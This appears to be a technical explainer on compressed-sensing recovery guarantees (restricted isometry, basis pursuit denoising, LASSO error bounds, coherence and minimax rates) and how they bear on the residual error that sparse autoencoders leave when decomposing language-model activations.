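# Stable sparse recovery under noise and the reconstruction error that sparse autoencoders leave

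## What is being recovered, and which error is being measured?

Sparse recovery is the problem of finding which few columns of a large matrix add up to an observed vector, and with what weights. The matrix has more columns than the vector has entries, so many sets of weights fit equally well. But the right set can be unique if only a few of its weights are nonzero. Compressed sensing, a branch of applied mathematics that took shape in the mid-2000s, gives conditions under which an efficient algorithm finds that set. Real observations also contain noise, and a recovery method is stable if a small amount of noise causes only a small error in the weights.

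People who study the inside of neural networks have a version of this problem. They suspect that a language model's internal state at any moment is a sum of a few meaningful directions from a very large set, and they use small auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate the sum into those directions. In practice, SAEs leave part of the state unexplained, which *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) calls "dark matter". The theorems of compressed sensing, the obvious theory for explaining this part, concern a different error from the one measured in SAE experiments.

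### Activations, features and superposition

Each layer of a language model produces a vector of d numbers, the activation h, for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, d is 2,304. A feature is a property that researchers assume has its own direction in this space, with a coefficient for how strongly it is present. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

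Suppose there are n features. Put their directions, each scaled to length one, side by side as the columns of a matrix A, the true dictionary, and put their coefficients into a vector x. Then

h = Ax + e

where at most k of the n entries of x are nonzero and e is whatever the sum leaves out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same model and describe the extra term as unmodelled structure or noise. Those are rather different things to put under one letter. Random jitter may mean nothing to the network, while structure that the list of features has missed may matter a great deal.

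Superposition is the case where n is larger than d. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must overlap, and reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others (interference). *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue as three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Dark red (one third red) then lands on the same point as salmon (full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue). If mixtures can contain at most two of the three colours, in nonnegative amounts, each point corresponds to only one mixture, but salmon and white are excluded because they need all three. Sparsity is therefore an assumption about which codes can occur, and the decoder will return a sparse answer even if that assumption is wrong.

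Nobody knows A, x or even n for a trained language model, and the equation itself is a hypothesis.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activation into a code z with m entries, most of them zero, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation ĥ:

z = σ(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and D is the learned dictionary, with m columns in d dimensions. The function σ makes z sparse. A ReLU sets negative entries to zero, a JumpReLU sets entries below a learned threshold to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W, b, c, D and any learned thresholds together to make the squared distance between h and ĥ small, and older designs also penalize the sum of the absolute values of z. The dictionaries are large. Korznikov, Galichin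 and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries with 73,728 columns on Gemma-2-2B, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, reached 16 million columns on GPT-4.

This differs from the textbook compressed-sensing problem in two ways. Compressed sensing normally takes the matrix A as known, but an SAE has to learn its dictionary from the activations. The SAE encoder also computes each code with one matrix multiplication and a threshold, instead of searching for the best code for each new vector as a compressed-sensing algorithm does.

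Two numbers summarise how an SAE performs. The first is the average number of active columns,

L0 = E‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ counts the nonzero entries of z and E is the average over inputs. The other is the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

which is 0 for perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that does no better than guessing the average activation every time. Many papers report explained variance, which is 1 − FVU, and the normalised error of Gao and colleagues is the same ratio under another name. Neither A nor x appears in either formula. That is why anyone can compute L0 and FVU on a real network, and also why the two numbers cannot certify that an SAE has found the right features.

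### Two errors

The residual is h − ĥ, a vector in the d-dimensional activation space. The coefficient error is the distance between the recovered coefficients x̂ and the true ones x, in the n-dimensional space of features. To see how they relate, suppose that the SAE has somehow learned the true dictionary exactly, and ignore the offset b. Substituting h = Ax + e gives

h − ĥ = A(x − x̂) + e

If the coefficients are exactly right, the residual equals the noise e. When e is nonzero, the residual can be zero only if A(x − x̂) cancels e, so the coefficients must be wrong. Because A has more columns than rows, it also maps some large changes in x to zero, and these changes do not affect the residual.

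Recovery theorems concern error in the coefficients. In *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, Candès, Romberg and Tao proved that under suitable conditions this error is at most proportional to the noise level. SAE training instead aims to reduce the reconstruction error. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contrasts this reconstruction objective with the ideal, in which the learned code equals the true feature values.

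A small case shows how far apart the two errors can be. The numbers are original arithmetic rather than a published result, and they use the three directions from the colour example:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Suppose the true code contains only the first feature, at strength 1, and noise adds 0.1 in the vertical direction, so h = (1, 0.1).

| Columns allowed | Coefficients found | Length of residual | Coefficient error |
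|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 on a₁ | 0.1 | 0 |
| Two | 1.058 on a₁, 0.115 on a₂ | 0 | 0.129 |

With one column, the best fit is a₁ at strength 1, which is exactly right, and the residual is exactly the noise. With two columns, solving 0.866x₂ = 0.1 for the second coefficient and then x₁ − 0.5x₂ = 1 for the first gives a perfect fit. Choosing the fit with the smaller residual would therefore select the wrong one, since the two-column fit includes a feature that was not there and makes the true feature's coefficient too large. Its coefficient error, 0.129, is slightly larger than the noise that caused it, because a₁ and a₂ are not perpendicular.

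The direction of the noise also affects which error it causes. If the same 0.1 had been along a₁, giving h = (1.1, 0), the one-column fit would have left no residual and a coefficient error of 0.1. When the set of active columns is correct, least squares fits the part of the noise that lies in their span, which causes error in the coefficients, and leaves the rest as residual.

### The same gap in trained SAEs

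Researchers measure the coefficient error on synthetic activations, where they know the true coefficients. They must first match learned columns to true ones, because an SAE's dictionary comes in no particular order and may not contain the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, combined about 20 of them without noise to make each activation, and trained SAEs with 3,200 columns and an L0 of 20. When all features fired equally often, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance. For one of these, BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a learned column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the true directions. When firing rates varied widely, as they do in practice, explained variance was about 71%, and recovery was 7 to 9% for the three weaker designs and 43% for TopK.

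The residual in this experiment holds roughly 30% of the variance, which is too much to count as excellent reconstruction, so the experiment does not show excellent reconstruction alongside very poor recovery. Two other experiments come closer to showing that the objectives conflict.

*Sparse but Wrong* uses noiseless toy data with 50 mutually perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, so there is no superposition. On average, 11 features are active per input. An SAE built with the correct dictionary but restricted to 5 active columns per input had a mean squared error of 4.88. An SAE trained at the same L0 reached 2.73 by blending features that tend to occur together into single columns. When too few columns are available per input, the wrong dictionary gives a lower reconstruction error than the correct one, and training will move towards it.

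Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tested a more elaborate encoder, matching pursuit, which picks one column at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. It explained more variance than any other design on their synthetic data but recovered the true features poorly. When they represented the same features in fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose and its feature recovery fell. They conclude that the encoder uses accidental overlaps between directions to improve the fit, as the two-column solution above does with a₂.

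### A zero residual is always available

In two dimensions, two non-parallel columns can reproduce any vector. In d dimensions, any d linearly independent columns form a basis, so they can reproduce any h exactly, even if the columns are random and have no meaning. Reconstruction therefore becomes trivial as k approaches d, which is why Gao and colleagues restrict their scaling law to small k.

They also point out that, at the opposite extreme, an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct perfectly with a single active column, because it would have a column pointing in every direction, but nobody would learn anything from it. This extreme is out of reach in practice. If activations in 2,304 dimensions could point anywhere, a dictionary that used one column at a time and left at most a tenth of any activation's squared length unreconstructed would need more than 10^1,000 columns, by a rough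 covering estimate that is again original arithmetic. Real activations are far more structured than that, but the estimate explains why a wider dictionary alone need not make unstructured noise disappear.

An error floor, the value that FVU appears to approach as the dictionary grows, therefore depends on the sparsity level, the family of dictionaries and the encoder, as well as on the activations. A low FVU is also weak evidence that the dictionary's columns are right. On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues held parts of the SAE at or near random values and still got an explained variance of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for fully trained SAEs.

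### What could cause a persistent residual

Gao and colleagues and Engels and colleagues both fit the residual with a curve that levels off above zero as dictionaries grow. To state the possible causes precisely, let xₖ be the true code with all but its k largest coefficients set to zero, where k is the number of columns the SAE may use. Then, by simple algebra,

h − ĥ = e + A(x − xₖ) + (Axₖ − ĥ)

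The first term is noise in the strict sense, a component of the activation that contains no features. If noise explains the reconstruction error, an SAE with the true dictionary and coefficients would still leave a residual, and its FVU would be close to the variance of e divided by the variance of h.

The second term is the error from a failure of sparsity, where the activation is a sum of features but more than k of them are active. The SAE then has to drop the rest or blend them into the columns it keeps. Allowing more active columns should shrink this error quickly. A wider dictionary helps only to the extent that single columns can represent common combinations of features. This error is not sharply separated from noise, because thousands of tiny contributions are hard to distinguish from noise with any method that searches for a few large ones.

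The third term includes every error in finding the k main features, and it has two possible causes. One is that the features overlap too much, or fire too rarely, for any feasible method to identify them from the available activations. If the SAE never learned a column for a rare feature, that feature's contribution stays in the residual, but ambiguity between codes may leave no trace there. Shi and colleagues note that when all three of the 120-degree features are active at equal strength, the activation is the zero vector, just as it is when no features are active. An SAE that sets every coefficient to zero then has a residual of zero, even though every coefficient is wrong.

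The other possible cause is the fitting method, which may miss a better code or dictionary available at the same sparsity and size. Shi and colleagues list several such known faults. The penalty on absolute values shrinks coefficients even when the directions are correct, and "dead" columns that never activate waste part of the dictionary. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead columns without countermeasures, and 7% in their largest SAE with countermeasures. One way to isolate the encoder's share of the error is to keep the learned dictionary and compute the codes with a slower algorithm. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) does this in its theoretical analysis, replacing the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit.

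These causes can all operate at once, and their sizes do not simply add up, because the third term can cancel part of the other two. This happened in the two-column fit, where an invented feature removed all the noise from the residual. On a real network, experimenters can observe only the left-hand side of the equation, so they have to infer the terms on the right from how the residual changes when they vary the dictionary size, the sparsity level or the encoder.

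## Why does a small error in the activation cause only a small error in the recovered features?

A small error in the activation causes only a small error in the recovered features when the true code x is sparse and the dictionary A satisfies a condition that prevents very different sparse codes from producing similar activations. Knowing A is not enough by itself, because some codes that reproduce the activation h exactly are arbitrarily far from x.

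### Replacing the count of features with a sum

The direct approach is to find the code with the fewest nonzero entries that fits h. Needell (2009) explains in *Topics in Compressed Sensing* that this would work without noise if no two codes with at most k active features gave the same activation. No other code as sparse as x could then fit h. But the search is NP-hard in general, so it's likely that no efficient algorithm exists. With 65,536 columns and 50 active features, there are about 10^176 possible sets of features to try (original arithmetic).

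Basis pursuit denoising (BPDN) replaces the count of nonzero entries with the sum of their absolute values:

minimise ‖u‖₁ subject to ‖Au − h‖ ≤ ε

Here u is any candidate code, ‖u‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, ‖·‖ without a subscript is ordinary length, and ε is a tolerance that should be at least as large as the noise. This problem is convex, so every local minimum is also global. Minimising the sum also favours sparse codes more than minimising squared length does. One coefficient of 1 and two coefficients of 0.5 have the same sum, but the pair has half the squared length, so minimising squared length tends to spread a code over many features.

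The LASSO puts the same two quantities into one objective:

minimise ½‖Au − h‖² + λ‖u‖₁

A larger penalty λ gives smaller coefficients and a worse fit. Here LASSO means the version with a penalty and BPDN the version with a tolerance, but the names have been used differently elsewhere. According to *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014), Tibshirani's LASSO of 1996 set a cap on ‖u‖₁, while the BPDN of Chen and colleagues (1999) used a penalty, and many authors now call both versions the LASSO.

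BPDN and the LASSO have the same solutions if ε and λ match. A LASSO solution û also solves BPDN when ε is the length of û's residual, because any other code that fitted at least as well and had a smaller sum of absolute values would have a lower LASSO objective. Conversely, a nonzero BPDN solution whose residual has length ε solves the LASSO with λ equal to the largest absolute inner product between that residual and any column of A.

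*Sparse Shape Reconstruction* (2013) describes the relation with a curve of the smallest achievable residual against the cap on ‖u‖₁. BPDN selects the point at a given height on this curve, while the LASSO selects the point with a given slope if the vertical axis shows half the squared residual.

In the example with three colour directions (the numbers are original arithmetic), the true code had a₁ at strength 1, and noise made the activation (1, 0.1). BPDN with ε = 0.1 returns 0.885 on a₁ and −0.058 on a₃, a coefficient error of 0.129. The LASSO gives the same code with λ = 0.087, but for the noiseless activation (1, 0), that λ corresponds to a tolerance of 0.087. The same penalty therefore corresponds to a different tolerance for each activation, which we can find only by solving the problem. An SAE with a ReLU could not produce the negative coefficient. Restricting BPDN to nonnegative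 coefficients reduces the error in this example to 0.045.

Lorenz (2011), in *Constructing test instances for Basis Pursuit Denoising*, makes the same point about needing the solution, and *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) concludes that the equivalence is of limited use for choosing parameters. The equivalence is useful inside solvers, though. For example, *PARNES* (2009) describes software that solves BPDN through a sequence of problems with a cap on ‖u‖₁, adjusting the cap until the residual matches ε.

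The versions also differ in how much a poorly chosen parameter increases the error. *Sensitivity of ℓ1 minimization to parameter choice* (2018) reports a simulation with almost no noise and about 1.3% of the coefficients active, in which moving the cap by less than 2% changed the error about a millionfold. In the same simulation, BPDN was less stable than the penalised version. With large noise, BPDN was markedly less stable than both other versions.

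### The restricted isometry property

The restricted isometry constant δₛ of A is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₛ)‖u‖² ≤ ‖Au‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖u‖²

holds for every code u with at most s nonzero entries. A matrix has the restricted isometry property (RIP) if δₛ is small for the relevant s, and then any s of its columns behave almost like perpendicular unit vectors. In the colour example δ₂ = 0.5, because a code on two of the three columns has its squared length multiplied by something between 0.5 and 1.5. All three columns add up to zero, so δ₃ = 1, the value at which the lower bound says nothing.

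The difference between two codes with k active features has at most 2k nonzero entries, so δ₂ₖ controls how close together A can put them. For two such codes x and x′,

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖Ax − Ax′‖ / √(1 − δ₂ₖ)

If the exhaustive search were feasible, stability would be easy to prove. The sparsest code that fits h to within ε has at most k active features, because x is a candidate. The images of this code and x are both within ε of h, so they are within 2ε of each other, and the coefficient error is at most 2ε/√(1 − δ₂ₖ).

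This argument used only the lower bound in the RIP. Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner (2010), in *Compressed Sensing*, observe that this bound makes it possible to tell sparse codes apart. They analyse the upper and lower bounds separately because Gaussian matrices stretch and shrink sparse codes by unequal amounts.

Random matrices have the RIP with very high probability. In the notation used here, with d measurements and n unknown coefficients, *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* gives the range

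k ≤ C · d / log(n/d)

for matrices whose entries are independent Gaussians of variance 1/d, and for matrices whose entries are ±1/√d with equal probability. The logarithm is what makes the result remarkable. Making the dictionary ten times larger costs only a modest reduction in the number of active features. For a random selection of rows from a Fourier matrix, the corresponding range in the same paper is d/(log n)⁶.

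*A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices* (Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues, 2008) proves the result with a concentration inequality and a covering argument. For a fixed code u and a random A, the probability that ‖Au‖² differs from ‖u‖² by more than a small fraction shrinks exponentially in d. To extend this to all codes on a given set of s columns, the proof only needs to check a finite grid of them, whose size grows exponentially in s. There are roughly (en/s)ˢ sets of columns. Adding up the failure probabilities over all grid points and all sets gives a small total as long as d is larger than a constant times s·log(n/s).

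Pfander, Rauhut and Tanner (2008), in *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation*, state a version of this result for random signs in which the constant is at most 23.15/δ², for a target δₛ ≤ δ. By this report's own calculation from their formula, with n = 65,536, certifying δ₄ₖ ≤ 1/5 for even one active feature would need d above 25,000. The width of Gemma-2-9B is d = 3,584. Random matrices of that size may still satisfy the condition, since the formula is only an upper bound on the d they need.

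Blanchard and colleagues compared the recovery guarantees that different methods of proof give. For large Gaussian matrices without noise, they found that the RIP could guarantee recovery of every k-sparse code only with d at least 317k. Donoho's geometric analysis of polytopes reduced this to 5.9k. Both figures are for the most favourable ratio of d to n. At d = 3,584 they allow at most 11 and 607 active features respectively, for the same matrices and the same algorithm. Blanchard and colleagues call the RIP "dramatically weaker" than the alternatives, but say people keep using it because it applies to many kinds of matrix and algorithm and can be used to prove stability under noise with little extra work.

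### The stable-recovery theorem and its proof

Candès, Romberg and Tao proved the following in 2005. If

δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2

then for every x with at most k active features and every e with ‖e‖ ≤ ε, the BPDN solution x̂ satisfies

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ C·ε

The constant C is about 8.82 when δ₄ₖ = 1/5 and about 10.47 when δ₄ₖ = 1/4. The bound is deterministic, so it holds even for noise that an adversary chooses with full knowledge of A and x. This makes the result strong, but it also explains why C is fairly large.

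The proof shows that the vector v = x̂ − x must be short. Here S is the set of k features active in x, and v_S is v with every entry outside S set to zero.

The first step limits Av, and it uses only the tolerance. Both Ax̂ and Ax are within ε of h, so by the triangle inequality

‖Av‖ ≤ 2ε

The authors call this the tube constraint because it confines x̂ to a tube around the set of codes that A maps to Ax. The tube is infinitely long because moving x̂ along any direction that A sends to zero leaves Av unchanged.

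The second step, the cone constraint, closes off those directions. BPDN picked x̂ although x was also a candidate, so ‖x̂‖₁ ≤ ‖x‖₁. Changing x by v can lower the sum on S by at most ‖v_S‖₁. Outside S, where x is zero, it raises the sum by the full ‖v_rest‖₁, where v_rest is the part of v outside S. The total cannot have gone up, and therefore

‖v_rest‖₁ ≤ ‖v_S‖₁

The absolute errors on the inactive features add up to no more than those on the k active features. In the colour example, A sends the direction (1, 1, 1) to zero. If only a₁ is active, this direction has a sum of 2 on the inactive features and 1 on the active one, so it breaks the constraint and BPDN's error cannot lie along it. The actual error was (−0.115, 0, −0.058), which satisfies the constraint because 0.058 is well below 0.115.

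The cone constraint does not make v sparse. It could still have thousands of tiny entries, and the RIP says nothing directly about such a vector. So the third step cuts v into sparse pieces. Sort the entries outside S from largest to smallest in absolute value, and let S₁ hold the first 3k of them, S₂ the next 3k, and so on. No entry in a block is larger than the average entry of the block before it. The length of each block is thus at most the previous block's sum divided by √(3k), and adding this up over all the blocks from the second onwards gives

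‖v_S₂‖ + ‖v_S₃‖ + … ≤ ‖v_rest‖₁/√(3k) ≤ ‖v_S‖₁/√(3k) ≤ ‖v_S‖/√3

The middle inequality is the cone constraint, and the last holds because the absolute values of a vector's k entries sum to at most √k times its length. The combined length of the small errors is therefore bounded, however many there are.

The fourth step bounds ‖Av‖ from below. Let S₀₁ be S and S₁ together, which makes 4k entries. The lower half of the RIP applies to this main part of v, and the upper half to each of the later blocks:

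‖Av‖ ≥ √(1 − δ₄ₖ)·‖v_S₀₁‖ − √(1 + δ₃ₖ)·‖v_S‖/√3 ≥ c·‖v_S₀₁‖

where c = √(1 − δ₄ₖ) − √((1 + δ₃ₖ)/3). Rearranging c > 0 gives exactly δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2, so the odd-looking condition in the theorem just says that the main part of Av is too large for the small blocks to cancel.

All that remains is to put the pieces together. The entries outside S₀₁ have a combined squared length of at most a third of ‖v_S‖², by much the same sorting argument, so ‖v‖ ≤ √(4/3)·‖v_S₀₁‖. Combined with the tube constraint, this gives

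‖v‖ ≤ 2√(4/3)·ε/c

With both constants at 1/5, c is 0.262 and the factor in front of ε is 8.82.

The proof no longer works if the tolerance is smaller than the noise, because x may not be a candidate. Then ‖x̂‖₁ ≤ ‖x‖₁ is not guaranteed, and the cone constraint can fail. A tolerance that is too large is safer. *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals* (Cai and Zhang, 2013) proves an error bound proportional to the sum of the noise level and the tolerance, so doubling the tolerance raises the bound by half if the two were equal to begin with.

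### Codes that are only roughly sparse

A second theorem in the 2005 paper drops the assumption that only k features are active. With xₖ again the code that keeps only the k largest coefficients,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ C₁·ε + C₂·‖x − xₖ‖₁/√k

Rauhut (2006), in *Stability Results for Random Sampling of Sparse Trigonometric Polynomials*, bounds the constants by 12.04 and 8.77 for δ₄ₖ = 1/5. If the coefficients follow a power law steeper than 1/i, the second term is of the same order as the error from keeping only the k largest entries of the true x.

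The second term gives a weaker bound when the tail is long and flat. In an example invented for this report, 50 features have strength 1 and another 1,000 have strength 0.01. The tail sums to 10, which makes the second term 12.4, although the whole code has a length of only 7.1. A code of all zeros would therefore have an error smaller than the theorem's bound. It can be better to count the tail as noise. If the 1,000 small contributions point in unrelated directions, their combined length is about 0.32, and the first theorem bounds the error in the 50 large coefficients by 2.8.

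### Could another method do much better?

Suppose an oracle reveals which k features are active. The problem then has fewer unknowns than equations, and least squares on the k active columns gives the coefficients directly. Let A_S be the matrix of those columns. The error that remains is

x̂ − x = (A_SᵀA_S)⁻¹A_Sᵀe

If e lies in the span of the active columns, the length of this error is between ‖e‖/√(1 + δₖ) and ‖e‖/√(1 − δₖ). With δₖ = 1/5, that is between 0.91 and 1.12 times the length of e.

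No method can avoid this, even one that knows which features are active, as the oracle does. Let w be a change to the active coefficients for which Aw has length 2ε. The activation halfway between Ax and A(x + w) could have come from x with noise of length ε, or from x + w with the opposite noise. Whatever code a method returns for this activation, its error in one of the two cases is at least half the length of w, and so at least ε/√(1 + δₖ).

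An error proportional to the noise is the best possible guarantee against arbitrary noise, and BPDN achieves it without requiring the active features to be known in advance. Only the constant can still improve, within the gap between 8.82 and roughly 1. The worst case also requires e to lie in the span of a few columns. Random noise mostly does not, so the guarantees for it are much stronger.

### Later conditions and the sharp threshold

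Candès simplified the condition in *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing* (2008), showing that δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 is enough. The constant δ₂ₖ matters because k-sparse codes stay distinct when it is below 1. Cai, Wang and Xu (2009), in *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants*, list later improvements of the bound to 0.4531 and 0.472. They also cite examples by Davies and Gribonval in which exact recovery fails with δ₂ₖ at 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 or above.

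Cai and Zhang closed the gap from below. They showed that

δₜₖ < √((t − 1)/t)

suffices for stable recovery for any t ≥ 4/3, which for t = 2 gives δ₂ₖ < 0.707. They also showed that nobody can raise this threshold. For any amount above it, however small, and for large enough k, there is a matrix that stays within that amount of the threshold and a k-sparse code that ℓ1 minimisation (the common name for methods like BPDN) fails to recover. The failure happens without noise, and with noise the error does not go to zero as the noise does. A separate sharp condition, from earlier work, is δₖ < 1/3.

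Their bound also has better constants. The table lists the factors that multiply ε when the tolerance equals the noise level, calculated here from the two published formulas. The last column uses t = 4 so that both columns depend on δ₄ₖ.

| δ₄ₖ | Factor from the 2005 proof | Factor from Cai and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.4 | 25.2 | 6.2 |

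The older proof gives a factor of 5.5 even for a perfect isometry, so a good part of the 8.82 comes from how the proof cuts v into blocks. All of these are worst-case bounds. The colour dictionary with one active feature has δ₂ = 0.5, which fails the 2008 condition but meets the sharp one. When the noise is 0.1, Cai and Zhang's formula allows a coefficient error of up to 1.18, which is more than the strength of the feature, while the actual error was 0.129.

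"Sharp" here means that no larger threshold on the restricted isometry constant would work for all matrices. A particular matrix can miss the threshold and still allow stable recovery. Sun (2011), in *Sparse approximation property and stable recovery of sparse signals from noisy measurements*, works with a weaker condition, that for some constants D and β every vector u satisfies

‖uₖ‖ ≤ D‖Au‖ + β‖u − uₖ‖₁/√k

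where uₖ keeps the k largest entries of u. If A sends u to nearly zero, then u cannot have most of its weight on k entries, which is the property that the 2005 proof needed all along. Sun proves that β < 1 is sufficient for stable recovery, and that any matrix with stable recovery satisfies the inequality for some finite β. The condition survives an invertible change of coordinates in activation space, with D growing at most in proportion to the distortion. The RIP generally does not survive one. Stretching a few axes can ruin the restricted isometry constants even though it destroys no information about the code.

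### What coherence can guarantee

Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov had proved a stability theorem for BPDN before the RIP result. It depends only on the coherence M, the largest absolute inner product between two different columns. Recovery is stable if

k < (1/M + 1)/4

and Pfander and colleagues restate the error bound, which for a tolerance equal to the noise level is

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − (4k − 1)M)

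When k is well below the limit, this factor is better than 8.82, but the limit is low. In d dimensions, the coherence of a dictionary with many more than d columns cannot be much below 1/√d, which is about 1/60 for d = 3,584. Even an ideal dictionary therefore gets a guarantee for at most 15 active features, with a factor of 2.4 at k = 5 and 15.5 at k = 15. For a dictionary of 65,536 random directions, the most similar pair has an inner product of about 0.10 by a rough estimate, which lowers the limit to 2.

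Coherence allows k to grow like √d, while the RIP allows it to grow almost in proportion to d. The coherence limit is lower because it is calculated as if every pair of active columns overlapped by the maximum amount M and all the overlaps pushed in the same direction. This gives δₛ ≤ (s − 1)M, which for 60 columns with M = 1/60 is 0.98, close to useless. In a random dictionary, the overlaps have different sizes and signs and partly cancel. Blanchard and colleagues give the typical range of squared stretching for s Gaussian columns as (1 ± √(s/d))², or 0.76 to 1.28 for 60 columns in 3,584 dimensions. The worst set of 60 in a large dictionary has a wider range than a typical one, but finding it means searching an enormous number of sets.

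Any dictionary that passes the coherence test has δ₂ₖ ≤ (2k − 1)M < 1/2, so it also satisfies Cai and Zhang's RIP condition, which requires only δ₂ₖ < 0.707. Combining the same bound on δ₂ₖ with their threshold extends the guarantee at M = 1/60 from 15 active features to 21. Guarantees for much larger numbers of active features require information about groups of columns larger than pairs.

That information is hard to get for a given dictionary. A computer can find M by comparing all pairs of columns, about two billion for n = 65,536. Finding δ₆₀ requires checking every set of 60 columns, and Blanchard and colleagues write that they have never seen anyone do this except for small matrices. The theorems for random matrices avoid this check by relying on how the matrix was drawn, but a learned dictionary is not drawn at random.

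## How much stronger are the guarantees when the noise is random?

Random noise does much less damage than worst-case noise of the same length. Suppose the entries of e are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance σ². The squared length of e is close to dσ², but the part of e in the span of k given columns has an expected squared length of kσ². With d = 3,584, as in Gemma-2-9B, and k = 60, that is about 1.7% of the squared length of the noise.

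The oracle's expected squared coefficient error is therefore about kσ² if the active columns are nearly perpendicular, whereas the worst-case theorem allows a multiple of dσ². The LASSO must also find which features are active, and its squared error is of order kσ² log n.

### Choosing the penalty

The LASSO leaves a coefficient at zero as long as the inner product of its column with the residual stays below λ in absolute value. The inner product of a unit-length column with the noise is a Gaussian of variance σ², and the largest of n such inner products is usually a little below σ√(2 log n). A λ much smaller than this would give nonzero coefficients to columns that match only noise, while a much larger one would distort the true coefficients for no benefit. For a dictionary of n = 2²⁰ columns (about a million), σ√(2 log n) is 5.3σ, and the probability that any column exceeds it is at most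 15% (original arithmetic). A dictionary one sixteenth the size would need a λ of 4.7σ, so the penalty hardly depends on n.

Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov (2008), in *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector*, proved error bounds for a penalty slightly above twice this level. The argument is short. The LASSO objective at x̂ is no larger than at x, and with v = x̂ − x as before, substituting h = Ax + e gives

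½‖Av‖² ≤ eᵀAv + λ(‖x‖₁ − ‖x̂‖₁)

The noise now appears only in eᵀAv, which is at most ‖v‖₁ times the largest inner product between e and a column. If λ is at least twice that inner product, eᵀAv is at most λ‖v‖₁/2. The last bracket is at most ‖v_S‖₁ − ‖v_rest‖₁, for the same reason as in the proof for BPDN. Together these give

‖Av‖² ≤ 3λ‖v_S‖₁ − λ‖v_rest‖₁

The left side cannot be negative, so ‖v_rest‖₁ ≤ 3‖v_S‖₁. This is the cone constraint again, with a factor of 3 because part of the penalty is used to control the noise.

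The proof also needs a condition on A. The restricted eigenvalue condition requires a constant κ > 0 such that

‖Av‖ ≥ κ‖v‖

for every v in this cone, whichever k features form S. Combining this with ‖Av‖² ≤ 3λ√k‖v‖ gives ‖v‖ ≤ 3λ√k/κ², and for λ = 2σ√(2 log n),

‖x̂ − x‖² ≤ 72 · kσ² log n / κ⁴

Bickel and colleagues put only the largest entries of v on the right side of their condition, which makes the condition easier to satisfy. Their constant is at least 128 instead of 72.

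The restricted eigenvalue condition requires only that A not map a possible LASSO error to nearly zero. Unlike the RIP, it doesn't limit how much A can stretch a code. It does imply that any 2k columns of A are linearly independent. Coherence below 1/(7k) guarantees the condition, but at a coherence of 1/60 this guarantee covers at most 8 active features.

Near-duplicate columns weaken the bound. If two columns have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the error that moves weight from one to the other lies in the cone and makes κ² at most 0.1, so the bound on the squared error grows by a factor of at least 100 (original arithmetic). Bickel and colleagues admit this weakness, giving the example of step functions, where neighbouring columns are almost identical even though sparse codes in them are very natural.

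### Could another method avoid the logarithm?

The minimax error is the smallest worst-case expected error that any method can achieve. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2009), in *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over ℓq-balls*, found matching upper and lower bounds for it. For unit-length columns and a well-behaved dictionary, the squared error is of order

kσ² log(n/k)

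so the LASSO is within a constant factor of the best possible unless k is close to n. Their upper bound comes from a search over all k-sparse codes, which is infeasible but works for some dictionaries where nobody has shown that ℓ1 methods do. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) describes the logarithm as the price of not knowing which coefficients are active.

*How well can we estimate a sparse vector?* (Candès and Davenport, 2011) shows that no design of A can avoid this extra error. The proof constructs a list of (n/k)^(k/4) sparse codes that are all far apart. A method with a small enough error could identify which code on the list produced a given activation, but a noisy activation carries enough information for that only if the codes are far apart compared with σ. The rate comes from the logarithm of the list's length, which is (k/4) log(n/k).

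Candès and Davenport's proof gives a constant of only 1/128 for large problems, which they say is probably far from sharp. With that constant, the logarithmic bound exceeds the oracle's kσ² only if n/k is above about 10^55. So at realistic sizes the proven lower bound is just kσ², and the result mainly describes how the error grows.

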